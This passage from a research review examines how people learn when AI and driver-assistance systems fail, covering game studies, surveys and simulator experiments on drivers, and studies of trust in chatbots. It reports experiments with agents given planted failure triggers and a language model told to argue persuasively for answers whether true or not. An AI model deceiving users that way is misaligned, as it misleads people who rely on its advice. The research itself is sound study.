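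The features were also unusually clear-cut. An object is either a circle or a square, but fog varies in density, so a driver has to learn both that fog matters and how much is too much. The game also shows the player just a few features that might be relevant, while a driver has to consider the weather, the light, the road surface, the traffic and much else.

In other ways, the game may make learning harder than it usually is. Players have no reason to suspect small circles before the first mistake, but a driver who knows that the car uses a camera can suspect fog in advance. Experts can also sometimes recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge of the task. Bansal and colleagues ruled this out so that differences in skill would not obscure how people learned the boundary.

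Players learned the result of each choice immediately. When results come late, people have more trouble connecting a failure with the conditions that caused it, as Parakh and Feigh's naval game suggested. The researchers leave open whether people would get better at this with longer experience.

Marvin also didn't display its confidence in its recommendations, so the game provides no evidence on whether a percentage beside each one would have helped. A percentage might have helped most when there was noise on both sides of the boundary, because the visible features explained the errors least well there, but only if Marvin's confidence had been lower for the stray errors. A developer can also move the boundary by updating the system, so a player who has learned it may have to relearn it.

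### Game agents with planted flaws

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) used a more complicated game in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, a study from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They paired people with AI agents in a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants had already played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They could choose whether to use the agent, and could also adapt their play to its strengths.

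The researchers had planted flaws in the agents. Under certain combinations of the troops' positions, health and numbers, an agent stopped attacking the enemy and walked towards it. For example, one agent failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agents performed poorly in about a third of the waves of enemies.

In the notation of Bansal and colleagues, that agent's error boundary is a single conjunction of two literals, as short as the one for small circles. But few players would think to check whether they have an odd number of marines, and the answer changes whenever a marine dies. A formula's length is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to learn unless the person is already considering the features in it. A player considering 50 two-valued features would have 4,900 possible two-literal rules to choose from,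 compared with 12 in the small-circles game.

In a study by Druce and colleagues, participants played a game alone, then with an agent, and then with an agent after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The explanations accompanied a replay of the game and identified what had led the agent to take each action. Participants' mental models and performance improved after the explanations, but the researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Some participants may still have learned the agent's flaws from experience without the study detecting it.

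After the explanations, the StarCraft players were better at choosing when to use the agent. Some also learned to prevent its failures by moving their own troops to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter. Players in the assembly-line game could only avoid acting on Marvin's mistakes. A driver is more like the StarCraft players, because slowing down before a bend may keep the car within the conditions it can handle.

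Experimenters guided participants through the interface, had them read the explanations aloud and asked them to reflect on what the explanations meant. The interface also showed the agent's prediction of its own performance. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning the causes of failure.

### Why people resist the right explanation

Druce and colleagues found that participants had formed strong beliefs about the agents before they saw any explanations, and that these beliefs were often wrong and hard to change. Several participants called the AI terrible after a few bad failures and were reluctant to use it at all. They were used to commercial games, whose developers make sure computer-controlled characters nearly always behave as players expect.

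Many participants explained the agents' behaviour as they would explain a person's, saying that an agent was overwhelmed or scared of the big enemies. When an agent attacked whichever enemy was nearest, one participant described this as a tactical plan to attack the biggest. A player who believes this will expect the agent to fail when the enemies are large, and will look for the wrong evidence.

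Others understood the correct explanation but rejected it, saying it made no sense because no human would fail that way. It is reasonable to start by assuming a system has human weaknesses when nothing else is known about it, but this can keep someone from considering the right failure condition. Clear contrasts between an agent's good and bad performances, together with a consistent explanation in the game's own terms, helped change these beliefs.

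The flaws that participants found strange in this study were artificial, but Druce and colleagues had earlier observed equally strange failures that nobody had planted. They trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but its score fell sharply when the researchers removed some or all of the enemies, or marked part of the board as already visited.

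A person would find a board without enemies easier. The agent had learned good moves for the situations it usually met, but no general rule that carried over to similar ones. Where it failed therefore had little to do with what a human player would find difficult. The agent was small and trained on a single game, so it is poor evidence of how often today's systems fail this way. It does show that skilled performance can mislead people about where a system will fail.

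### When there is no condition to learn

Many laboratory studies of automation have no conditions of failure for participants to learn, because the researchers fix the number of failures in advance and scatter them at random through the session, as Hutchinson and colleagues did with the vessels on the maritime display. Participants can learn only how often the automation fails.

The reliability of automation in aviation and defence often depends on the context, and experienced operators learn to predict when they will have to step in. A study with random failures can't detect that ability. Its participants may have tracked the system's average reliability only because the failures had no pattern to learn, so we can't conclude from such studies that people base their trust only on the average.

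Random failures are still a fair model of some real ones, such as a component that breaks without any outward sign. But findings from random failures should not be extended to failures in fog without further evidence, which is still scarce. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

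Laboratory studies also tend to include far more failures than people meet at work, where automation may be nearly perfect. People often miss the first failure and detect later ones better, so a session with many failures can make them look more vigilant than they would be on the job. Frequent failures also give them more mistakes to learn from. The worker in the small-circles game accepted at least five wrong recommendations before finding a rule with two literals. If a system failed once in 1,000 cases, a worker would need to see about 5,000 cases to meet five failures.

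## What do drivers learn about the limits of driver assistance?

A driver can use driver assistance for months without encountering some of the conditions in which it fails, so experience alone may be a poor way to learn its limits.

Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. A car that combines it with adaptive cruise control has partial automation, which the engineering association SAE International classes as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives bends and stationary vehicles as examples of situations that are difficult for adaptive cruise control. Lane centring needs lane markings that its sensors can detect, so heavy rain or roadworks can stop it from working.

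### How much do owners know?

Huang and colleagues surveyed 287 users of driver assistance in China, about half of them Tesla owners. Respondents judged 49 statements about what the systems can and can't do. Their average scores were 68 for the functions of adaptive cruise control, 62 for the systems' limitations and 56 for lane centring. Scores for limitations ranged from 15 to 92. They rated their familiarity with driver assistance at 8.2 out of 10 on average, but the familiarity questions covered how experienced they were, whether they adopted such technology early and how easily they learned it. Someone can truthfully give high answers to all three without knowing where the system fails.

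Only 27 respondents (9%) fell into a group with relatively strong knowledge of both adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Cluster analysis grouped respondents by how similar their scores were, so the 9% does not measure how many drivers know enough to be safe. The sample was also young (30 on average) and 91% male.

Huang and colleagues review earlier surveys that differ on how many owners know the limits of driver assistance, and much of the difference may come from the questions. In one survey, about 70% of 130 owners of a Volvo model knew that adaptive cruise control has difficulty on curves and roundabouts. In another, Dickie and Boyle found that only 42% of owners knew all three limitations they were asked about. If three-quarters of owners knew each limitation, and knowing one did not affect the chance of knowing another, about 42% would know all three.

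Some car owners don't know which driver assistance systems they have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 1,487 Americans with cars from 2021 or later whether their car had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, which helps the driver stay in lane. All of these models had both as standard, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, but 17.1% of respondents said their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it lacked lane keeping assistance.

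Respondents were wrong more often about lane keeping than about adaptive cruise control, yet they were slightly more confident about it (77.5% were "very" or "fully" confident in their answer, compared with 73.4%). Mohammad and colleagues conclude that confident owners are overconfident, especially about lane keeping. This conclusion relies on comparing a five-point confidence scale with percentages of right answers, and it isn't obvious what percentage "very confident" should correspond to. The comparison between the two systems is safer because it doesn't depend on that percentage.

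Every car had both systems, so a respondent who said yes to everything would have been right every time, and the survey could detect only wrong denials. An owner who wrongly denies having adaptive cruise control probably doesn't use it and so misses its benefits. Relying on a function the car lacks would be more dangerous, but the survey could not measure how often that happens.

Confident respondents who were right were more likely than those who were wrong to say they had used the system or that a dealer had explained it. Owners of newer cars were also more accurate. For lane keeping, accuracy rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models. The statistical model accounted for how long people had used their car, so the difference may arise because newer cars make the function more noticeable.

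### Limits that drivers forget

Manuals list limits, so drivers who read them start with some knowledge of where the system fails. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied what happened to that knowledge on the road. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the section on it in the owner's manual, then drove a test car along the same route ten times over two months.

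Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Acceptance of the system settled by the second. Both followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, under which each further round of practice adds less than the one before. If *G* is the gap between a driver's trust after the first drive and its eventual level, the gap that remains after *N* drives is

*G* × *N*^(−*b*)

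where *b* sets the speed of learning. With *b* at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, half of the gap remains after four drives and a quarter after 16. A driver's attitude to the system therefore takes shape in the first few drives, when the driver has met few of its limits.

Walker and colleagues report that limits drivers did not encounter on the road disappeared from their mental models. This is odd if drivers learn by the delta rule and keep a separate estimate for each condition. Drivers who never drive in heavy rain see no outcomes there, so their estimate for heavy rain should remain what they learned from the manual.

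Drivers may have forgotten what they read. Or success in other conditions may have raised their estimate of how well the system works in rain, as it would for someone with a single estimate for all weather. A reminder should help a driver who has forgotten the warning, but may do little for one who remembers it and no longer believes it. All 15 drivers did the same ten drives, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. It would have needed a comparison group who read the manual but did not drive.

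Drivers are most likely to forget the limits they rarely encounter. If a condition turns up on one drive in 20, about 60% of drivers will complete their first ten drives without meeting it, and will first meet it after their trust has settled at a high level. A driver who never goes out in snow loses little by forgetting that snow is a problem, but forgetting becomes a problem if that driver moves somewhere snowy or goes on a skiing holiday.

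Drivers also start with different beliefs. Researchers have compared people who read a description of adaptive cruise control that covered all its potential failures with people who read one that left failures out or was wrong. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, which draws on several studies of in-vehicle automation, reports that incorrect and incomplete mental models converged as drivers gained experience. But the initial model still mattered for learning, trust and drivers' awareness of potentially critical situations.

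Experience plausibly corrects some mistakes and creates others. A driver who wrongly expects trouble on gentle bends will soon see the car handle them, but may go a year without seeing anything to confirm a correct expectation of trouble in fog. Walker and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that meeting many kinds of situation can also improve drivers' inferences about situations they have not met. That would require drivers to have some idea of what the situations have in common, such as poor visibility.

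### The theories drivers make for themselves

For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers, who explained why they thought their cars behaved as they did. All had owned their car for at least six months, and 12 drove Teslas. Perry and Ammari call these explanations folk theories, meaning informal accounts that people build from use rather than technical knowledge.

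Many of the drivers' theories were about what the car could detect. One driver who had noticed poor performance in fog attributed it to sensors that depend on light. Another thought the system switched itself off in bad weather because it could no longer detect the lines on the road. A third had watched the car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Several drivers avoided using the system where they expected trouble, such as on a seaside street full of tourists.

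Some drivers had opposite theories about why their systems failed. One thought the system failed when there was too much around it, such as pedestrians and moving vehicles. Another thought it failed on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it had too little input. Both could be right, since one drove a Tesla and the other a Polestar. Perry and Ammari did not test any of the theories against the cars' performance, and the drivers had few ways to test them.

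Drivers can learn a useful rule even when their explanation of a failure is wrong. One driver described roadworks where the painted line ran underneath a concrete barrier, and concluded that anyone who sees this must take control. The rule works whether or not the driver understands how the camera detects lines, because the cue is visible in advance and leaves little doubt about what to do. In the terms of the assembly-line game, the rule may be overfitted, since faded lines elsewhere could cause the same failure.

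Drivers had no such rule for phantom braking, in which the car brakes suddenly for no apparent reason. One driver suspected that overpass shadows caused it and another suspected an optical illusion in the front camera, but neither could predict when it would happen. Without a cue, drivers have to stay alert all the time. The second driver described staying a fraction of a second away from grabbing the wheel, and found this exhausting.

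Interviews with volunteers can't show how common any theory is. Perry and Ammari recruited partly through social media and at charging stations, and people who enjoy talking about their cars are probably more likely than others to have theories about them.

Novakazi (2025), in *Perception’s Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, looked for patterns across four studies. A 2018 online survey covered more than 2,000 drivers in Germany, Spain, China and the United States. In Gothenburg, researchers collected seven months of data from 132 cars and interviewed 12 drivers who were new to partial automation. The other two studies took place on public roads, with 20 novices in the San Francisco Bay Area and 16 in Gothenburg. Both used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does some of the driving that participants think the car is doing.

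In all four studies, drivers thought about when they could use the system. In the interviews and road studies, they also talked about what the car did and what they still had to do. Their ideas came from many sources besides experience with the system. A car brand's reputation could make them trust a function before trying it, and they carried over expectations from other cars. One participant in Gothenburg believed they had read about how well the system worked in cities, although it was a prototype that existed only for the study.

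Drivers also inferred a great deal from how the car drove. They thought a system was more capable when it required less of them. One participant praised the car for noticing a vehicle joining the motorway and slowing smoothly to let it in. But this was a Wizard of Oz study, so a hidden human driver may well have been responsible. Even when the skill is the system's own, it is weak evidence about the system's limits, as the Amidar agent showed.

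### Using assistance where it is not meant to work

Drivers in Novakazi's survey often reported using their systems outside the operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions in which the manufacturer intended a system to be used. These might include motorways in dry weather. One participant in a later study thought that people who trust the car can use it "almost anywhere".

Some drivers may use driver assistance where it doesn't work because they don't know its limits. In the survey by Dickie and Boyle that Huang and colleagues describe, drivers who were unaware or unsure of the limits of adaptive cruise control were more willing to use it in situations beyond its capabilities. The causation could run the other way, because drivers who intend to use the system everywhere have little reason to learn what it can't do. The survey also recorded what drivers said they were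 willing to do, which may differ from what they do on the road.

Drivers can use a system outside its intended conditions without seeing it fail, because those conditions do not coincide with the error boundary. A manufacturer may advise against using a system in heavy rain even though it works on most rainy trips. If it fails on 2% of them, about two in three drivers who ignore the advice will complete their first 20 such trips without a failure. They may conclude that the manufacturer was overcautious, and they would be right about the typical rainy trip. But a 2% chance of failure can still be far too high when the result might be a crash, as the earlier calculation with gains and losses showed.

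Drivers in Novakazi's studies also mentioned tiredness, boredom and stress when explaining their use of assistance. One switched it on during early drives when not fully alert, or when there were distractions, as "sort of an extra safety". The system may catch some of a tired driver's mistakes, but partial automation also relies on the driver to catch the system's mistakes, and a tired driver is worse at that.

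Official investigators have linked misplaced reliance to deaths. Novakazi recounts a May 2016 crash in which the driver of a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The car neither warned of the collision nor slowed down, and the driver did not intervene. In its 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board described the driver's part in the crash as "inattention due to overreliance". Drivers may look away because they trust the car, but they may also trust it for too long while watching the road.

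### When the car fails without warning

Knowing a system's limits may help drivers react faster when it fails. Huang and colleagues cite a simulator study in which Gaspar and colleagues found that drivers with strong mental models of adaptive cruise control responded faster than those with weak ones in edge cases, where the system failed to detect an object ahead. Huang and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which people who had read an information booklet about driver assistance responded faster when they had to take over, and kept a steadier position in the lane. But people who read booklets may also be more careful drivers in general.

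*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), a smaller experiment by Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, put 26 people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, into a critical situation. It suggests that the users' mental models of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, but that their trust in it did not. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect of trust, but the result is plausible. A driver who knows that the system can miss a stationary car has a reason to brake on seeing one, whereas general trust or distrust is not specific to that situation.

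Knowledge may also reduce trust. Huang and colleagues report that in a North American survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, people who did not own driver assistance systems trusted them less if they had better mental models of them.

None of this shows how drivers change with repeated use of a system. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites four-week trials on motorway-type roads in which drivers became more likely over the weeks to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel while partial automation was on. The cars had systems from 2017, before regulators required new systems to monitor where the driver is looking.

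Nkusi and colleagues ran two simulator studies in Munich, with 45 people in all. Each person made five 25-minute drives, one or two days apart, through a simulated city in a partially automated car. A camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute.

In the spring study, the car handled everything for the 22 participants until the last drive. The 23 people in the autumn study encountered five limits on every drive, including certain left turns, a give-way junction, heavy rain and a post van blocking part of the lane. Each time, four seconds before the automation switched off, the car sounded a signal and displayed a message telling the driver to take over.

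About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, every driver encountered a failure that the car did not warn them about. A construction barricade blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h sign about 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to either, and the display still showed the automation as active. A driver travelling at 30 km/h would hit the barricade 5.79 seconds after passing the sign.

| | No announced limits | Five announced limits per drive |
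|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Average trust score over the five drives | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Time spent looking away from the road | About 20% | About 20% |
| Did not intervene before the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered announced limits reacted faster. A randomly chosen driver from this group would have been faster than a randomly chosen driver from the other group about 67% of the time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 84%. There were too few near-collisions and collisions to establish a difference between the groups by themselves.

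Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering limits calibrates drivers' trust. Their results support this much less well than they support the finding on reactions. The group that encountered limits trusted the system less, but the difference was already fairly large before the first drive (*d* = 0.74), when nobody had encountered a limit. Changes in trust over time also did not differ significantly between the groups. In both, the trust people reported before each drive rose over the first few sessions and fell after the drive with the failure.

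The researchers ran the studies in different seasons and did not assign people to them at random. The autumn participants may have been warier from the start, or something in their introduction to the system may have made them warier. Greater wariness could also explain some of the difference in reactions.

It is also unclear what drivers learned from the limits. By the time of the failure, drivers in the autumn study had met at least 20 limits, and the car had announced every one. They could reasonably have learned that the car always gives a warning, which would have made them slower to react to a failure without one. Nkusi and colleagues had considered this possibility beforehand. But the drivers were faster, which suggests that they had learned something more useful, perhaps that they might have to drive at any moment. They had also practised taking control 20 times, while the others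 had hardly needed to, and practice alone might have made them quicker without changing what they believed.

The researchers recommend that cars announce their limits, and that designers prefer too many warnings to too few. They also note that drivers will meet fewer limits as systems improve, so they could be less prepared for the rare failures that remain.

### Watching the road and expecting to act

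The groups in Munich spent the same share of time looking away from the road but reacted at different speeds, so how much they looked away can't explain the difference.

Drivers in the group without limits seemed to take more long glances away from the road, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically. Drivers in the group with limits looked at the instrument panel more, which the researchers take as a sign of better monitoring. But looking at the panel also takes a driver's eyes off the road. It would help a driver notice a message about taking over, but the car gave no message when it failed to respond to the barricade.

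Long glances are dangerous in that situation. A driver who looked away as they passed the sign could keep looking away for five seconds before the monitoring system gave its first warning. That would leave 0.79 seconds before the collision, giving the driver almost no chance to avoid it, even though the car would have complied with its monitoring rules throughout.

Even a driver who sees the barricade at once still has to judge that the car will not respond to it. On every earlier drive, the car had slowed for lower speed limits and responded to traffic, so waiting for it to brake is understandable. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 km/h. At that speed, it covers 17 metres in about two seconds. A driver who realises that the car isn't braking only when it should have started therefore has about two seconds to react before reaching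 the barricade.

This driver is attentive by any measure of gaze but still comes close to a collision because their expectations are wrong. They perceive the situational cue correctly but don't connect it with failure, because their mental model doesn't include the possibility that the car might ignore a barricade. The car's failure to slow for the 10 km/h sign should have been an early warning, but only a driver who considers that the car might be wrong would recognize it as one.

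It is hard to say how many of the late drivers in Munich were of this kind. Nkusi and colleagues analysed gaze only up to the start of the failure, so their results do not show who was looking at the barricade as the car approached it. Some of the 34 drivers who did not intervene before the sign may have been looking elsewhere, some may have expected the car to brake, and some may have reasonably judged that they still had time.

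The distinction matters for car design because a camera can track where drivers look but not what they expect. If late reactions come from long glances, stricter limits on glances should help. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that monitoring systems also track how many glances last longer than about a second. If late reactions come from expecting the car to handle the hazard, drivers need to learn which hazards it may not respond to, or to get a signal when it has not responded, such as a drop in displayed confidence.

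### What simulators, road studies and surveys can show

A simulator is the only one of these settings where researchers can let a car drive at a barricade without warning. They can give every driver the same failure at the same point, and they could also assign drivers to conditions at random, which would support firmer conclusions about cause than the Munich studies do. However, drivers in a simulator can't be hurt in a crash. The Munich drivers also had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. The researchers asked them to make the journey as comfortable as possible, but reminded them before each drive to monitor the system.

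Participants may also expect a surprise. In the spring study, glances away from the road seemed to get longer with each drive up to the fourth, then got shorter on the fifth, before anything had gone wrong. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that this happened because people expected a surprise in the last session. If so, drivers looked more watchful in the simulator than they would be on an ordinary commute.

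Data from real cars avoid that problem. The 132 cars in Gothenburg recorded speed, location, time of day and the state of the windscreen wipers, so researchers could see the conditions in which drivers switched the system on or off. To learn why, they had to interview some of the drivers afterwards. Serious failures are also rare, and researchers can't stage them in traffic. Road studies are therefore better at showing how knowledge and habits develop than at showing what happens in the critical two seconds.

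Surveys reach far more people and can cover many countries. They are the best way to find out how common a misconception is, if the researchers know the right answer for each respondent's car. For this reason, Mohammad and colleagues excluded 427 people whose cars were not on their list of eligible models. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether ignorance leads to misuse, and people may describe their own driving too favorably or remember it wrongly.

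None of these methods alone can show whether a driver's beliefs match the error boundary of their own car. Researchers could ask owners where on their usual routes the system will fail, then compare the answers with the car's records. Those records may be hard to get. Perry and Ammari asked all 16 of their interviewees whether they had access to their car's data. Only one, who lived in California and had a legal right to request it, shared her Tesla's logs, and she had never looked at them before.

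## Where do people expect a chatbot to fail?

Adaptive cruise control does one job, and its manual can list the conditions in which it works badly. A chatbot accepts almost any question, so nobody can write an equivalent list for it, and no user can try every kind of question before relying on it. Users have to use the few answers they have seen to judge how well it will answer new questions.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. (A large language model is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Here *b*(*x*) is a person's belief that the model will answer question *x* correctly, and *b*(*x* | *y*) is that belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, *y*. The difference between the two is what the person has inferred about *x* from *y*.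 People then use the model for the questions they believe strongly enough it will answer correctly, so their inferences determine which questions it gets.

A more capable model can have a worse record in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the second see it succeed at multivariable calculus, conclude that it can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, the second model is right only two-thirds of the time, while the first is always right.

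This comparison leaves out what people lose by not using a model. With 30 questions of each kind, the second model gives 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while the first gives 30 right answers. The second is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey to find out how people generalise. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

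Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would, and used its predictions to choose more informative pairs. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that didn't, the final version identified the one that did about 81% of the time. A simpler program, given only whether the earlier answer was right, did so 60% of the time. People therefore generalise in a fairly regular way that depends on what the questions are about.

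The program predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs more often than a right one (46% of the time, compared with 32%). Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs, because the program was trained on so many pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the survey answers showed the same pattern. The program also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would affect beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, but that a right answer would hardly affect them.

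Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. A model gets credit when people correctly expect it to succeed or fail. When correctly expected successes and failures counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57. When the score was weighted for a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

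The second ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the scores are so close and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The ranking is also out of date, since the models are from 2023 and early 2024. With the 99% weighting, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that, whichever model it was, people gave it on average about a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it went on to fail.

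Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which football player was in which position, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't say which of two actions was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

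A person who fails an easy question will usually fail harder ones too, so it makes sense to infer more from that failure than from a failure on a hard question. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI in the same way, and call this human projection.

In projection, people assume that success depends on the solver's ability and the task's difficulty, and that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. In an invented example, a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong solvers succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while weak solvers succeed on 70% and 10%. The table shows what a person should conclude from a single result.

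| What the person sees | Chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Failure on an easy task | 14% |
| Failure on a hard task | 31% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% |
| Success on a hard task | 86% |

If both kinds of task are equally hard for the AI, these conclusions are wrong. A failure should then count the same whether or not people find the task easy.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people, and its success had no clear relation to human difficulty. The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10 percentage points of extra difficulty, predicted success fell by about 6.5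 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. After participants saw one result, their revised predictions matched the pattern in the table, with the largest drops after failures on easy problems.

Participants' predictions for ChatGPT followed human difficulty only half as closely as their predictions for people did, so they didn't treat it just like a person. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and with other models or subjects, what is hard for the AI may be related to what is hard for people. Where it is, projecting human difficulty onto the AI is a good guess.

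Another experiment tested whether projection persists after people gain experience. Participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times, half on problems people find easy and half on problems people find hard, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose a solver for ten more problems of each kind, where the best choice was the human for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

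When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% used it for everything. Making an AI seem human may therefore lead people to expect it to succeed and fail where a human would.

However, more than half of the participants divided the work, even with the human-like AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory of projection predicts that people who see the AI do better on one kind of task will conclude that it is better at both, and so never divide the work. Most people can evidently learn that an AI has an unfamiliar pattern of strengths when someone labels the two kinds of task and reports every result. Using the AI for everything was also a small mistake, which lost people about 1.2 right answers in ten easy problems. Each group had fewer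 than 60 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Each question had two wrong answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but only one was a misunderstanding that a person might have made. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food.

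Parents who saw the less humanlike mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than parents who saw the more humanlike ones. When they later chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use Dewey, so the difference in actual use is much less certain.

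Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, since Dewey's answers are mostly very useful. But two answers that are equally useless to a parent can still differ as evidence about the system. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may be misreading many other questions, and the parents couldn't know whether it was. They would notice such a mistake at once, though, so it is less likely to mislead anyone than a plausible answer with the wrong safety advice.

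People judge other kinds of AI in a similar way. In experiments from *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would easily have seen the person.

### What people expect before they see any results

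*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared what people expect of AI with what they expect of other people. The study's 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AIs and people with similar accuracy on each topic, so participants had no good reason to rate one above the other. Two-thirds of the participants learned the actual scores after each set.

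On average, participants who never learned the scores rated other people 0.8 points higher than themselves and the AI 3.0 points higher. Feedback corrected most of this within four to six sets. But after all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than people who were just as accurate.

Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to infer people's mental models from these estimates. The method treats a test score as the pupil's ability minus the test's difficulty, plus some random variation. Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, but both can be estimated from the scores of many pupils on many tests. Kelly and colleagues applied the method to the scores that participants *predicted*, so it estimated the abilities that participants believed the AI or the other person had.

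They then compared a version in which a participant credits the AI with one general ability against a version with a separate ability for each of the four topics. They fitted both to the first 12 sets and used them to predict the participant's estimates for the last four. There are 13 possible scores, so random guessing would give the participant's actual estimate a probability of 8%. The one-ability version typically gave it about 16%, and the four-ability version about 18%. Participants seemed to distinguish between topics, though accounting for this improved the predictions only modestly.

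Participants believed that an AI that was good at one topic would be good at the others. They believed this less about humans, although the actual relation between topics was similar for both. After the first round with a less accurate AI, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It resembles the driver's use of one estimate for all weather, and the partial carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues measured.

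This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which seeing one answer rarely changed people's beliefs about another. But a single answer is weak evidence, whereas Kelly's participants repeatedly saw the same AI's scores out of 12. The survey's respondents also may not have bothered to report a shift of one or two points. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another explanation, that people generalise between subjects when they think both depend on the same ability, as with mathematics and physics but not mathematics and literature.

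The AIs in the trivia study were question-answering systems from before the spread of ChatGPT, and the participants were all crowd workers, so the 3.0-point figure may be different today. The study's comparison between AI and people of equal accuracy is more likely to still hold, because it doesn't depend on how good the AI was.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Most of the people in these experiments learned whether the AI had been right. But people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they often can't tell whether its answer is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

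Participants first answered 30 difficult questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

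| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers | Switched when the adviser had always been right | Switched when it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
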